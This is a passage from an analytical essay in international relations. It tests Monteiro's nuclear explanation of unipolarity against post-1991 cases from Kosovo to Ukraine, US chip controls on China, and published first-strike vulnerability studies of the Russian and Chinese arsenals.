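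The Brazil-based political scientist Oliver Stuenkel made a similar point in his *Book review* (2015). He expected sceptics to ask how a Chinese government would answer nationalists who complained about American destroyers a few miles off the coast. He wrote that a rising power gains little status or self-respect by leaving security in its neighbourhood to a distant foreign power. According to Stuenkel, Monteiro recognised the danger of nationalism but thought that even a nationalist leader would find a global military competition too expensive.

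Monteiro agreed that China was engaged in an "impressive military buildup" to pursue its secondary interests in East Asia. He denied that this was balancing as he defined it, because China was not trying to match the American ability to fight far from home. Even if the United States left East Asia altogether, he wrote, it could intervene elsewhere without worrying about Chinese forces, and the world would remain unipolar.

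This reply defends Monteiro's claim about global power but narrows what his theory explains. If China could push American forces out of East Asia, it would have checked the United States in the region that matters most to China, and most people would call that balancing. Beckley adds that a state secure in its own region can more easily extend its reach beyond it. Monteiro's reply succeeds only for readers who accept his definition of balancing, and under that definition the nuclear explanation covers less than it first seems to. It can explain why China did not build a global rival to the American military, but not why China would leave American power unchallenged in its own region.

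### Tariffs and chip controls as a test

Until about 2018, events fitted the theory. The United States supported China's entry into the World Trade Organization in 2001, and American companies invested heavily in China. Monteiro noted in the roundtable that China's economy had become larger relative to the American economy than the Soviet economy ever was, yet China had kept a small nuclear arsenal and a regional military. He took this as evidence against the preponderance explanation, because earlier challengers had taken on stronger opponents from a weaker position than China's. But he admitted that two decades were not enough for a definitive test.

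American policy then changed. The first Trump administration put tariffs on most Chinese goods in 2018 and 2019, and the Biden administration kept them. The second Trump administration raised its new tariffs on China to 145 percent in April 2025 and agreed a truce in May. In October 2022 the United States also began to require licences, which it rarely granted, for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the machines to make them. It widened these controls in 2023 and 2024. President Trump loosened them in 2025, when he allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip and announced in December that the much stronger H200 could be sold too.

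Whether these measures amount to economic containment depends on how one reads Monteiro's book. In a passage that Layne quotes, Monteiro says the unipole must avoid actions "directed at containing major powers' economic growth", and gives limits on trade, investment and raw materials as examples. The chip controls limit trade. Xi Jinping said in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States were containing and suppressing China. American officials replied that the controls protected national security and were not meant to stifle the Chinese economy. The tariffs are even harder to classify because the United States also imposed them on its allies in 2025.

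The controls' effect on growth is also disputable. By official figures, China's economy grew about 5 percent a year from 2023 to 2025, and its trade surplus passed a trillion dollars. The controls cover only the most advanced of the many chips China buys. But if AI becomes a main source of economic growth, controls on a few types of chip could hold back the whole economy, and the case for calling them containment would be much stronger.

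If they do count, Monteiro's theory implies that China should have started to build conventional forces able to rival the American military around the world. There is no sign of this in its spending. The military's share of national income has not risen. China's announced defence budget grew by 7.1 percent in 2022 and 7.2 percent in each of the next three years, well below the 12.2 percent announced in 2014, when the United States was still accommodating China's growth.

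China's military reach has grown more noticeably. Its third aircraft carrier, the *Fujian*, entered service in November 2025, and in June of that year two Chinese carriers operated in the Pacific at the same time for the first time. But the *Fujian* was already afloat in June 2022, four months before the chip controls, so it cannot have been a response to them. China still has only one acknowledged military base of its own overseas, in Djibouti, and it opened that in 2017. *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition*, an article in a Central European security journal, concludes that the world is still unipolar because regional rivalries confine China's rise. (China has also expanded its nuclear arsenal quickly, but Monteiro's prediction is about conventional forces.)

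China's most direct responses to American pressure were economic. It invested more in its own chip industry and restricted exports of gallium, germanium and later rare earths, which foreign manufacturers find hard to replace. The rare-earth restrictions helped bring about a wider trade truce in late 2025. These responses fit the model by Monteiro and Debs better than they fit the 2014 book. In that model, a state with economic influence of its own is harder to pressure. A government that can retaliate through trade has less need to build a global navy.

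### Could the theory fail?

On a strict reading, the record since 2018 so far counts against Monteiro's theory, because the United States restricted trade and China did not begin the global build-up he predicted. But large forces take a decade or more to plan and build, and only four years have passed since the first chip controls, so the build-up may still come.

A defender of the theory can also explain away contrary evidence in several other ways. If China stays a regional power, the defender can say that the controls were too narrow to count as containment. If China builds a global military, the defender can say that the same controls were containment. And if China does so while the United States is accommodating, Monteiro allows that it may be an "intrinsically revisionist" state, to which the prediction does not apply. He told his critics that he valued theories that evidence could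 prove wrong, and he faulted one of Layne's arguments because evidence could not. His own conditions have the same problem unless someone specifies beforehand how much economic pressure is too much and how soon a rival should respond.

One could make them more precise. For instance, it would count heavily against the theory if American restrictions clearly slowed Chinese growth for ten years and China still spent under 2 percent of its income on a mainly regional military. It would count just as heavily if China rapidly built up long-range forces during a decade of open trade and a stable regional order.

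### If nuclear weapons became obsolete

In the roundtable, Monteiro wrote that technological advances might one day make nuclear weapons obsolete, and that new weapons might let other states defend themselves without nuclear ones. He called these "interesting possibilities for future research" and said they left the basic logic of his theory intact.

Monteiro defines major powers as states that could avoid defeat by the strongest one, and nuclear weapons are only the present means of doing so. If the United States could disarm Russia or China, or stop their missiles from arriving, his logic may still hold, but it would predict balancing. Either country would become a minor power, however many warheads it owned, and its survival would again depend on matching American strength, alone or with allies. Monteiro wrote that without the nuclear revolution a unipolar world "would quickly disappear".

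American restraint would also reassure them less. A state with a secure deterrent can accept a promise to respect its region and its trade because it will still be safe if the promise is broken, but a state without one would have to trust the United States with its survival. It would have the same reason to rearm that Monteiro attributes to Iraq and North Korea, and the United States would be just as tempted to strike first. Unlike Iraq, however, Russia and China could ally with each other.

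Nuclear-armed rivals might not have time to catch up. Monteiro limits his theory to a world in which the strongest state cannot control how other states behave abroad. If the United States gained enough power to do that, he would call it a hegemon, and his theory would no longer apply.

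## What nuclear deterrence did not protect for Russia and China

After 1991 Russia and China wanted more than safety from conquest. Russia wanted a say in European security and influence over the former Soviet republics. China wanted to bring Taiwan under its rule. Political scientists call such aims secondary interests, meaning whatever a state values beyond its survival. The name is slightly misleading, because governments often go to war over these interests.

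John Glenn used this distinction against Craig in *The flawed logic of a MAD man* (2011). He objected that Craig treated security as only the safety of a country's territory. Glenn argued that on secondary issues, states still have to answer conventional forces with conventional forces, as they did before 1945. He expected a balance of power to return, and thought it had not yet done so because no country or coalition was strong enough. His view is close to the preponderance explanation. If he is right, nuclear weapons kept Russia and China safe from invasion, but the two countries put up with other American actions because they were too weak to stop them.

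### Wealth and survival

Economic strength is hard to class as a secondary interest, because a state can collapse without being invaded. Alex Lombard's 2007 University of Sydney honours thesis, *Second-Strike Nuclear Forces and Neorealist Theory*, starts from the premise that nuclear weapons cannot protect a state's economy, a point Monteiro later made too. Monteiro expected a state under economic pressure to build up its conventional forces, while Lombard expected nuclear states to compete over wealth and technology instead. Lombard also considered epidemics, cyberattacks and rising seas, and concluded that economic pressure was the only way a government could deliberately endanger a nuclear-armed state without inviting nuclear retaliation.

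The main example is the Soviet Union, which broke up with its nuclear arsenal intact. Western trade restrictions had worsened its economic problems, and in 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev described the country as "surrounded not by invincible armies but by superior economies." The Soviet case shows that a nuclear state can collapse, but it is weaker evidence that a rival can cause the collapse, because historians still disagree about how much the outside pressure mattered.

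Lombard adds that if an embargo put a nuclear state's survival in immediate danger, the state would probably respond as it would to a nuclear first strike. A rival can therefore use only pressure that does its damage over years.

The evidence for the period after 1991 is mixed. France and Britain cut their military spending while disputing subsidies to Airbus and Boeing with the United States, which fits the argument, but countries without nuclear weapons also have trade disputes. China fits less well because it announced a 17.8 percent rise in its defence budget in March 2007. Lombard suggests that Chinese leaders may have wrongly believed that military superiority still mattered. A simpler explanation, based on Glenn's argument, is that China wanted conventional forces for disputes that its nuclear weapons could not settle.

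### Why threats are weaker when less is at stake

A threat to retaliate is most believable when the defender's survival is at stake. Suppose a nuclear war would destroy a state that values its survival at 10,000 units and its influence over a neighbour at 50. If an invader is about to destroy the state, the state will lose the 10,000 whether or not it fires its missiles. If the neighbour is about to join a rival alliance, the state can either accept a loss of 50 or start a nuclear war and lose 10,000. Its rivals can safely assume that it will accept the smaller loss. It could still risk nuclear war to make them back down, but with these numbers the risk would have to stay below half a percent.

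*India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (Kapur 2005) explains that the United States had a similar problem in Western Europe in the 1950s. NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions, against about 30 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe and at least 60 more in the western Soviet Union. It relied on American nuclear weapons to make up the difference, but an American president was unlikely to sacrifice American cities for France or Germany. The United States therefore stationed troops and short-range nuclear weapons in Europe. A Soviet attack would involve these forces immediately, and the fighting might escalate to nuclear war even if no president had decided to start one.

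### The stability-instability paradox

When two countries are both safe from a disarming attack, smaller wars between them may become more likely. According to Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia*, the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart argued in 1954 that the hydrogen bomb made limited wars more likely to the extent that it made full-scale war less likely.

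The idea later became associated with the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who explained it in a 1965 essay, *The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror*. If neither side can destroy the other's nuclear forces, and both know it, each can start a conventional war with less fear that it will turn nuclear. If one side could disarm the other, even a border clash might set off a race to fire first, so both would have reason to avoid one. Nuclear stability therefore makes lower-level conflict more likely. Snyder acknowledged the opposite argument, that the danger of gradual escalation might discourage small attacks.

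*Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Kroenig and Trager 2015) tested the paradox on pairs of nuclear-armed states between 1950 and 1992. It counted a pair as stable if each country could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland. Militarized disputes were about ten times as likely in stable pairs as in unstable ones. Countries might have built long-range missiles because they already expected trouble, but Kroenig and Trager found no sign that this explained the result. Their evidence is thin for the present question because it contains only 46 disputes, some of them only threats or shows of force, and ends just as American dominance begins.

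If escalation is unlikely, the paradox favours the side with the stronger conventional forces on the spot. Kapur points out that this cannot explain why Pakistan, whose army was weaker than India's, sent forces into Indian-held territory at Kargil in 1999. In his view, Pakistan took the risk because the real danger of escalation discouraged India from launching a full-scale counterattack. Nuclear weapons can therefore encourage limited wars both when the risk of escalation is low, which gives the locally stronger side more freedom to attack, and when it is higher, which can protect a weaker attacker from a full response.

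### Kosovo and the Belgrade embassy, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia from 24 March to 10 June 1999 to stop its campaign against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Russia had old ties to the Serbs, but it also cared about its status, and NATO had bypassed Russia's veto in the UN Security Council. Russia also worried about the precedent, since it had separatists in Chechnya.

President Boris Yeltsin warned in April that the conflict could lead to a European war and possibly a world war, but NATO kept bombing. The air campaign did not threaten Russian territory, and Yeltsin was very unlikely to risk the destruction of Moscow to defend Belgrade. Russia suspended cooperation with NATO and then helped persuade Yugoslav President Slobodan Milošević to accept a settlement.

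Russia had slightly more success when it sent a small force. On 12 June about 200 Russian troops drove in from Bosnia and occupied the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital, before NATO forces got there. General Wesley Clark, NATO's American commander, wanted to block the runways. Mike Jackson, the British general in charge on the ground, refused and said he was not going to start a third world war. NATO took the risk of escalation created by these troops more seriously than it had taken Yeltsin's warnings, but Russia still did not get the separate peacekeeping zone it wanted.

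On the night of 7 May, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The United States apologised and blamed faulty maps, but China rejected this explanation. The attack humiliated the Chinese government but did not threaten its survival, and nuclear retaliation was out of the question. China suspended military contacts and talks on human rights, and later accepted compensation. Its leaders also sped up work on advanced conventional weapons, which is consistent with Glenn's argument.

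### NATO enlargement

Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO twelve days before the bombing of Yugoslavia began. Seven more countries joined in 2004, including the former Soviet republics of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania. Russia was losing influence over countries that Moscow had controlled fifteen years earlier.

Russia's nuclear weapons were of little use against NATO's expansion because nobody had attacked Russia. The new members had asked to join, and a threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia's membership would not have been believable. Russia negotiated instead, and in a 1997 agreement NATO said it had no plans to put nuclear weapons in the new member countries or to station substantial combat forces there permanently. The agreement gave Russia some reassurance about an attack but no veto over who could join. In 2007 Russia suspended its participation in a treaty that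 limited conventional forces in Europe.

Russian leaders also described NATO enlargement as a military danger. Before the 2022 invasion, Vladimir Putin said missiles in Ukraine could reach Moscow within minutes. If such missiles could destroy Russia's command posts before the country had time to retaliate, they would threaten its survival as well as its influence.

Russia's behaviour towards Finland suggests that it was not very worried about a NATO invasion. When Finland joined NATO in 2023, Russia's land border with the alliance more than doubled. Yet Russia had already moved many troops from the Finnish border area to Ukraine. A government that expected NATO to invade would probably not have left that border so weakly defended.

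### The Taiwan Strait crisis and its consequences

China considers Taiwan part of its territory. In June 1995 the United States allowed Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, to visit Cornell University, and China saw the visit as a step towards formal independence. It fired missiles into the sea north of Taiwan that summer and near the island's two main ports in March 1996, shortly before Taiwan's first direct presidential election. The United States sent two aircraft carriers and their escorts to the area, and Lee won the election easily.

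During the crisis a Chinese general reportedly told Chas Freeman, a former American defence official, that Americans cared more about Los Angeles than about Taipei. He was probably right, but the American carriers still came. China's arsenal could discourage an American attack on Beijing, but the carriers did not threaten China's survival, and China had promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. To drive the ships away with a nuclear threat, it would have had to break that promise and risk its own destruction.

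China spent the next decades building forces meant to make operating near Taiwan so dangerous for American ships and aircraft that the United States would stay out of a war or arrive too late. It bought four Russian destroyers armed with missiles for attacking large warships, and a dozen Russian submarines. It then developed the DF-21D, a ballistic missile designed to hit a moving aircraft carrier about 1,500 kilometres away, and the longer-range DF-26, which can reach the American base on Guam. American planners call this approach "anti-access/area denial".

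This case supports Glenn the most. China had a nuclear deterrent but still built conventional weapons specifically for use against American forces.

### Georgia, 2008

In April 2008 NATO promised Georgia and Ukraine that they would become members, without setting a date. Russia strongly opposed the promise, but its nuclear arsenal had prevented neither the promise nor the American training of Georgian soldiers.

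War broke out that August over South Ossetia, a region that had broken away from Georgia with Russian support. A European Union inquiry later found that Georgia had begun the open fighting by shelling the regional capital, but that much of Russia's response went far beyond reasonable defence. Russian troops defeated the Georgian army in five days. Russia then recognised South Ossetia and Abkhazia, another breakaway region, as independent states, citing Western recognition of Kosovo as a precedent.

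The United States flew Georgian troops home from Iraq and sent humanitarian aid, but it did not fight. Fear of escalation was probably one reason. The United States was also fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Georgia mattered much less to it than to Russia. The war in Georgia is close to what Snyder described, with the locally stronger power attacking while nuclear weapons made a wider war unlikely. Russia still relied on its army to win, and the army's poor performance led the government to begin a major reform of its conventional forces that autumn.

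### Ukraine, 2014 and 2022

Russia had more at stake in Ukraine. In February 2014, the Ukrainian president fled the country after months of protests, which had begun when he refused to sign an agreement with the European Union. His successors were likely to move Ukraine closer to the West. Russia seized Crimea, where its Black Sea Fleet had its main base, and backed an armed uprising in eastern Ukraine. Putin later said he had been ready to put Russia's nuclear forces on alert. Western governments responded with sanctions and limited military aid.

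Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine in February 2022, and Putin warned that any country that interfered would face consequences it had never experienced. Joe Biden refused to send American troops or enforce a no-fly zone, saying that a direct conflict between NATO and Russia would be World War III. Western countries also delayed sending more powerful weapons. Ukraine received long-range rocket artillery in mid-2022, Western tanks in 2023 and F-16 fighters in 2024. The United States did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia until November 2024.

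Kapur's account of Pakistan fits this part of the war better than Snyder's argument does. Russia's conventional forces were weaker than NATO's, and the danger of nuclear war helped keep NATO from joining the fighting. Deterrence also protected NATO countries. Russia did not attack the bases in Poland through which Western weapons reached Ukraine.

Russia's arsenal did not make Ukraine surrender. Russian forces had to withdraw from around Kyiv within six weeks, and at the end of 2025 Russia held only about a fifth of the country. Russia did not retaliate with nuclear weapons even after attacks on its own territory. Ukrainian troops occupied part of its Kursk region in 2024, and in June 2025 Ukrainian drones hit bases for nuclear-capable bombers. Neither attack endangered the Russian state, and using nuclear weapons might have brought the United States into the war and led China and India to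 stop supporting Russia.

Russia acquired attack drones from Iran and artillery shells from North Korea to keep fighting. In June 2024 it signed a mutual defence treaty with North Korea, which sent thousands of soldiers to fight in the Kursk region. Waltz had argued that allies add little to a nuclear deterrent, but he also recognised that allies can combine their conventional armies. Russia was not prepared to use nuclear weapons in this war, so extra shells and soldiers were useful again.

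### Financial sanctions

Within days of the 2022 invasion, the United States, the European Union and their partners froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total. They also cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments. Putin compared the sanctions to a declaration of war, but he did not respond with nuclear weapons. A nuclear response would have risked Russia's existence to recover the reserves.

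Russia limited transfers of money abroad and sold more oil to India and China. Its trade with China rose from about $147 billion in 2021 to $240 billion in 2023, much of it in roubles and yuan. After 2014, it had prepared for sanctions by creating its own card payment system and reducing its dollar reserves. Russia's economy shrank by less than 2 percent in 2022 and grew by about 4 percent the next year, helped by heavy military spending.

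These events support Lombard's view that nuclear states remain vulnerable to economic pressure and will try to reduce their dependence on others. They are weaker evidence on whether such pressure can destroy a state, because the sanctions were not a total embargo. Europe continued to buy Russian gas, and the effects on investment and technology may take many years to appear. The same uncertainty about slow economic harm applies to American limits on chip exports to China.

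### Did balancing ever stop?

China built missiles to attack American ships, and Russia reformed its army and used it to keep neighbours out of the Western camp. One can read this as evidence that balancing against the United States never stopped, unless balancing has to be global, as it does in Monteiro's definition.

Defenders of the nuclear explanation can argue that these efforts were regional because survival was not at stake. A state that does not expect to be conquered can concentrate on the disputes it cares about, which are mostly nearby. But regional forces are also cheaper than global ones, so the preponderance explanation predicts much the same pattern.

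The kinds of forces China built are better evidence of whether it feared an invasion than where it put them. Between 1997 and 2017, China announced cuts of about a million people to its armed forces, mainly in the army, while it expanded its navy and missile forces. If it had feared an American invasion but could not match American power overall, it would have had good reason to keep a very large army to defend its territory. The cuts suggest that it did not expect to need one. This favours the nuclear explanation over the one based on American preponderance, although China would have made the same choice if it believed that the United States had no wish to invade.

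Glenn's objection leaves open why Russia and China did not form an alliance to defend their secondary interests. American strength is part of the answer, but the two countries' interests also differed. China never recognised South Ossetia, Abkhazia or Russian rule in Crimea. During the war in Ukraine it bought Russian oil and sold Russia machine tools and electronics, but sent no troops. Russia endorsed China's claim to Taiwan without promising to fight for it.

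Fear of conquest by the United States would have given Russia and China a strong reason to defend each other despite these differences. If their nuclear weapons had already removed that fear, neither was willing to fight for the other in most of the disputes that remained.

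## How secure the Russian and Chinese deterrents were

A nuclear deterrent can replace a coalition only if its owner expects part of it to survive an attack. In the first fifteen years after the Cold War, when the American lead was widest, Russia and China both had reason to doubt that part of theirs would survive. Most of Russia's missile submarines sat in port, and China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the American mainland, all at fixed sites.

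### The arithmetic of a first strike

Suppose an attacker fires two warheads at each of a country's 100 missile launchers, and each warhead independently has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target. A launcher survives only if both warheads fail, and the chance of that is 20 percent of 20 percent, or 4 percent. On average, 4 launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.96 to the 100th power, or about 2 percent.

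If each warhead has a 95 percent chance of destroying a launcher, each launcher has only a 0.25 percent chance of surviving. The average number of survivors falls to 0.25, and the chance that none survives rises to about 78 percent. The 95 percent figure is realistic for silos. In *Assessing the Lethality of Conventional Weapons against Strategic Missile Silos*, the Princeton researcher Ryan Snyder puts an American nuclear missile's chance of destroying a silo at typically well above 90 percent.

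A 78 percent chance of destroying every launcher is still dangerous, because it leaves a 22 percent chance that at least one survives. In the earlier example of a state considering a conquest, the attack was worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation was below 1 percent. Each warhead would have to be about 99 percent effective to make the chance of any launcher surviving that low.

These figures assume that the warheads succeed or fail independently and that the defender does nothing before they land. The table shows what happens when either assumption is wrong.

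| 100 launchers, two warheads fired at each | Average number that survive or launch in time | Chance that none does |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads 80 percent effective, independent | 4 | 2% |
| Warheads 95 percent effective, independent | 0.25 | 78% |
| 95 percent effective, but the two warheads aimed at each launcher succeed or fail together | 5 | 0.6% |
| 95 percent effective, with a 10 percent chance of a fault that cuts every warhead to 50 percent | 2.7 | 70% |
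| 95 percent effective, with a 10 percent chance that the defender launches everything first | 10 | 70% |

The third row could describe an attacker with slightly wrong coordinates for some launchers. Both warheads aimed at each of those launchers would miss, so the second would add nothing. The fourth row could describe a guidance error that appears only in wartime. Such an error could go undetected in peacetime because nobody has fired hundreds of these missiles at once over their wartime routes.

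Shared errors can also help the attacker. Suppose its warheads are equally likely to be 99 percent or 61 percent effective, an average of 80 percent. The chance that no launcher survives is then about 50 percent, compared with 2 percent if the warheads were known to be 80 percent effective. But the attacker would learn how effective its warheads were only after the attack.

The last row is about warning time. Blair and Chen (2006), in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy*, explain that a land-based missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to arrive, which gave both superpowers time to fire their own missiles before the incoming ones landed. Being ready to do this, called launch on warning, made a first strike much less useful from the 1970s on. Missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in 15 minutes or less, but they were too inaccurate to destroy silos. In 1992 the United States began to deploy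 submarine missiles that were accurate and powerful enough to do so. Blair and Chen estimate that these could arrive a few seconds to a few minutes before Russia managed to launch.

### A model attack on Russia

Lieber and Press, in *The Rise of U.S. Nuclear Primacy* (2006), applied calculations of this kind to Russia's actual forces. They used "nuclear primacy" to mean the ability to destroy all of an opponent's nuclear weapons in a first strike. By their count, Russia had 58 percent fewer intercontinental missiles and 80 percent fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last days. Russia's submarines made about two patrols a year, down from 60 in 1990, and its warning radars had a gap facing the Pacific.

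Lieber and Press's computer model assigned the most accurate American weapons to the hardest targets, such as silos, and the fastest to the Russian forces that could react soonest. It sent 2,890 warheads against 799 targets, an average of 3.6 each. They assumed a surprise attack in peacetime, with Russia's submarines in port and its mobile missiles either in their garrisons or in places the Americans had already found. They also assumed that Russia could not launch anything before the first warheads landed.

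The simulated attack had a good chance of destroying every Russian bomber base, submarine and intercontinental missile. The result held when Lieber and Press made the American warheads 20 percent less accurate, cut their reliability to 70 percent or made the silos 50 percent harder. They cautioned that a real attack might fail and was unlikely to happen, but concluded that Russia could no longer count on being able to retaliate. In a longer article, *The End of MAD?* (2006), they expected the balance to shift further towards the United States.

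### The American and Russian replies

In *Nuclear Exchange* (Flory, Payne and colleagues, 2006), Peter Flory, an assistant secretary of defense, denied that the United States was pursuing a first-strike strategy. He pointed to the large cuts in its arsenal and said that its forces existed to retaliate. Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, added that the United States had retired its best silo-destroying missile and had almost no defence against a nuclear attack. Lieber and Press replied that the remaining weapons had become much deadlier. For example, the navy was fitting about a thousand submarine warheads with a fuse that let them explode at ground level, which is useful mainly against very hard targets.

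Russian specialists disputed the facts. Podvig (2006), in *Open to question*, noted that the United States had also cut its missile force by half since the Cold War, so a smaller arsenal did not prove decay. Russia had successfully tested missiles that had spent 25 years or more in their silos. About half of its land-based missiles would soon be on trucks, and very little was known about how often those trucks went on patrol. Podvig also argued that missiles fired through the radar gap could not reach all the targets in a first strike, so Russia would certainly have some warning.

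Experts with access to intelligence told Blair and Chen that Russia usually had one or two regiments of truck-mounted missiles in the field, and occasionally three, with about nine missiles in each. Public estimates of the accuracy of American weapons varied by 30 percent or more, and Lieber and Press had used optimistic ones. The attack also required American bombers, which carried no nuclear weapons in peacetime. The first bombers would take at least 12 hours to get ready and most of the force about three days, and Russia would probably notice the preparations. Blair and Chen concluded that between a handful and several dozen Russian missiles would survive.

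However, they thought an attack on Russia's command system might succeed where an attack on its missiles would fail. If American warheads killed Russia's leaders and cut their communications, Russia might have no usable weapons left, however many missiles were intact. The 2006 model did not include this kind of attack, so in one respect it was too favourable to Russia.

The assumption of complete surprise is the hardest to defend. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (2007), a set of letters by Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School pointed out that the United States would have no reason to attack in calm times. It might have one in a crisis, but Russia would then send its submarines to sea and its truck-mounted missiles into the forests. The United States would therefore rarely have both a reason to attack and the chance to do so by surprise.

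Lieber and Press answered that great powers do not usually leave their forces open to a surprise attack, least of all Russia, which had suffered one in 1941. They added that Russian submarine crews were losing their skills, so sending the boats to sea might not protect them for much longer. The warning about crews is fair for the future, but Wirtz's argument is better for the period the model covered, because Russia was vulnerable mainly while it chose to stay at low readiness, and it could change that within days.

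### Better accuracy and better sensors

Lieber and Press (2017) later made a broader argument that did not depend on Russia's poverty. They attributed the new vulnerability of silos, trucks and submarines to computers. Greater accuracy raises the chance that each warhead destroys a silo, and better sensors make it possible to target trucks and submarines as well.

The first half of this argument is better supported. Ryan Snyder found that American cruise missiles with conventional warheads could destroy silos about as reliably as nuclear missiles could. A country that relies on silos therefore also has to worry about conventional attacks, which a president might find easier to order than nuclear ones.

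The evidence that mobile forces were vulnerable is weaker. Rodriguez (2019), in *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?*, reviewed the technology for finding them and concluded that it did not yet threaten submarines, bombers in the air or missiles on trucks. Blair and Chen had reached a similar view in 2006, adding that simple countermeasures could defeat many new sensors. AI could make mobile forces easier to find, but that possibility came too late to affect deterrence in the 1990s or 2000s.

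### China's small force

China's arsenal was far more vulnerable than Russia's. According to Lieber and Press's 2006 article, China's entire intercontinental arsenal consisted of 18 missiles at fixed sites, each with one warhead. China stored the warheads separately and kept the missiles unfuelled, because the liquid fuel corroded them within a day. Fuelling took about two hours. China had no working missile submarine and no advanced warning system, so it might not have known about an attack until the warheads exploded. Lieber and Press thought the United States could have disarmed China even after Chinese forces had gone on alert.

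The arithmetic partly supports them. If the United States fired two warheads at each of the 18 missiles, and each warhead was 90 percent effective, the chance of destroying them all would be about 83 percent. With four warheads each, or 72 in all, it would be over 99.8 percent. An attacker with thousands of warheads can keep adding more against so few targets until the remaining risk is tiny.

Extra warheads do not help an attacker destroy a missile it does not know about. If American intelligence put the chance of a hidden missile at 5 percent, the risk would stay at 5 percent however many warheads the United States used. In the earlier example, a 5 percent chance of retaliation was enough to make conquest not worth the risk. China was reportedly building decoy silos, which would have added to the uncertainty. But Lieber and Press calculated that China would need almost a thousand decoys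 to be as hard to attack as Russia, and they saw no sign of that many.

This kind of doubt had helped protect China before. American leaders considered attacking its nuclear programme in 1964, before its first test, but decided against it. Blair and Chen list poor information about where the facilities were among the reasons. The United States also expected its allies to object and knew that China could rebuild.

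Some scholars think China deliberately relied on an attacker's uncertainty. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese specialist in arms control, calls this "first-strike uncertainty". He modelled attacks on China's forces and concluded in 2020 that its ability to retaliate had never been assured, but that Chinese leaders had set a very low standard for what was enough to deter. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel, scholars based in the United States, interviewed Chinese experts and reported in 2015 that China intended to keep a force designed only for retaliation and would not try to match the American arsenal.

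China's behaviour during the Cold War fits this account. Blair and Chen point out that it never rushed to catch up, although both superpowers had far larger arsenals and had threatened it. Its leaders believed that nobody could turn nuclear superiority into real political pressure. Blair and Chen acknowledge that a shortage of money may have been another reason. They add that by 2006 Chinese strategists were more worried about accurate conventional weapons and missile defences than about an American nuclear attack.

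### How small a chance is enough?

China was safe with 18 missiles only if a 5 percent chance of losing a city was enough to deter an attacker. Tom Sauer of the University of Antwerp thought it was, arguing in the 2007 letters that one accurate and invulnerable weapon is enough. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, called it the prevailing opinion that even one nuclear explosion in a large American city would be unacceptable to the United States.

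Lieber and Press replied that governments have often taken bigger gambles. Germany lost more than two million people after invading France in 1914, and Japan attacked the United States in 1941 even though the American economy was several times larger. In the 1950s the United States planned to launch an all-out nuclear attack if a Soviet invasion of Western Europe seemed imminent, though American leaders expected to escape retaliation but were never sure. They dropped the plan only when they concluded that enough Soviet weapons would survive to destroy several cities.

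These examples show that a small chance of disaster does not always deter. But in each case the leaders believed a great deal was at stake, and the American plan would have been a response to a Soviet invasion of Europe. The United States had nothing comparable to gain from attacking Russia or China in the 1990s, so a low standard was probably enough, though it might not have been in a war over Taiwan.

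### Why the superpowers kept racing

The arms race is a wider problem for the nuclear explanation because it continued after both superpowers had second-strike forces. Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) examines how the United States competed between 1969 and 1979. The country invested in weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, occasionally tried to protect its population, and planned for a long nuclear war. A decade of arms talks achieved little more than limits at very high numbers.

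Green explains this by describing the nuclear balance as "delicate". The stalemate depended on technology that could change and on each side's judgement of the other's forces, so neither side could be sure that it would last. A state might therefore compete to keep its own second-strike capability or to take away its opponent's. How hard it competed depended partly on domestic politics, because leaders considered which side could more easily pay for an arms race. Green notes that Monteiro and Ikenberry both built their theories of American dominance on the idea of a secure second strike, so both theories would be much weaker if he is right.

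Lieber and Press reached a similar conclusion in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), arguing that this competition was rational. Craig and Amadae accept that the United States may be close to being able to disarm its rivals, but deny that the competition was unavoidable. In the 1970s American officials adopted a strategy of preparing to fight and win a nuclear war, and President Carter approved it in a 1980 directive. Craig and Amadae attribute this change to domestic political choices, because no new Soviet weapon had forced it.

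The April 2026 Stimson Center report argues that a state needs enough surviving weapons to do unacceptable damage, and that having more looks like preparation for an attack and leads others to build more too. It also cites a study by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann in which attempts at coercion succeeded only 16 percent of the time when just the coercing state had nuclear weapons, compared with 33 percent when the coercing state had none.

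This is a good argument against seeking superiority, but it does not address Green's point that states cannot be sure enough of their weapons will survive. A government could agree with everything in the Stimson report and still build more missiles because it feared losing the ones it had.

What happened after 1991 counters Green's argument better than either reply does. If nuclear states compete whenever they might lose their second-strike capability, Russia and China should have raced to protect theirs in the 1990s, but neither did. Russia could not afford to, but China, whose economy was growing fast, still had only 18 intercontinental missiles in 2006. The delicate balance that Green describes may matter most to rivals who already expect a war.

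China has since expanded its arsenal, but the growth came well after the period when it was most exposed. SIPRI estimated that in January 2025 China had at least 600 nuclear warheads, Russia about 4,300 and the United States about 3,700, excluding retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

### No coalition when the arsenals looked weakest

Blair and Chen date the collapse of Russia's nuclear forces to 1991, when Russia sharply reduced its submarine and truck patrols. Accurate American missiles soon put its silos at risk as well. By their account, the collapse had none of the effects that Lieber and Press predicted. Russia and China did not start an arms race or become readier to fire first, and the United States did not consider attacking them. The two countries did not form an alliance either. In 2006, Safranchuk saw why American nuclear superiority might push them to cooperate but thought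 a nuclear alliance unlikely.

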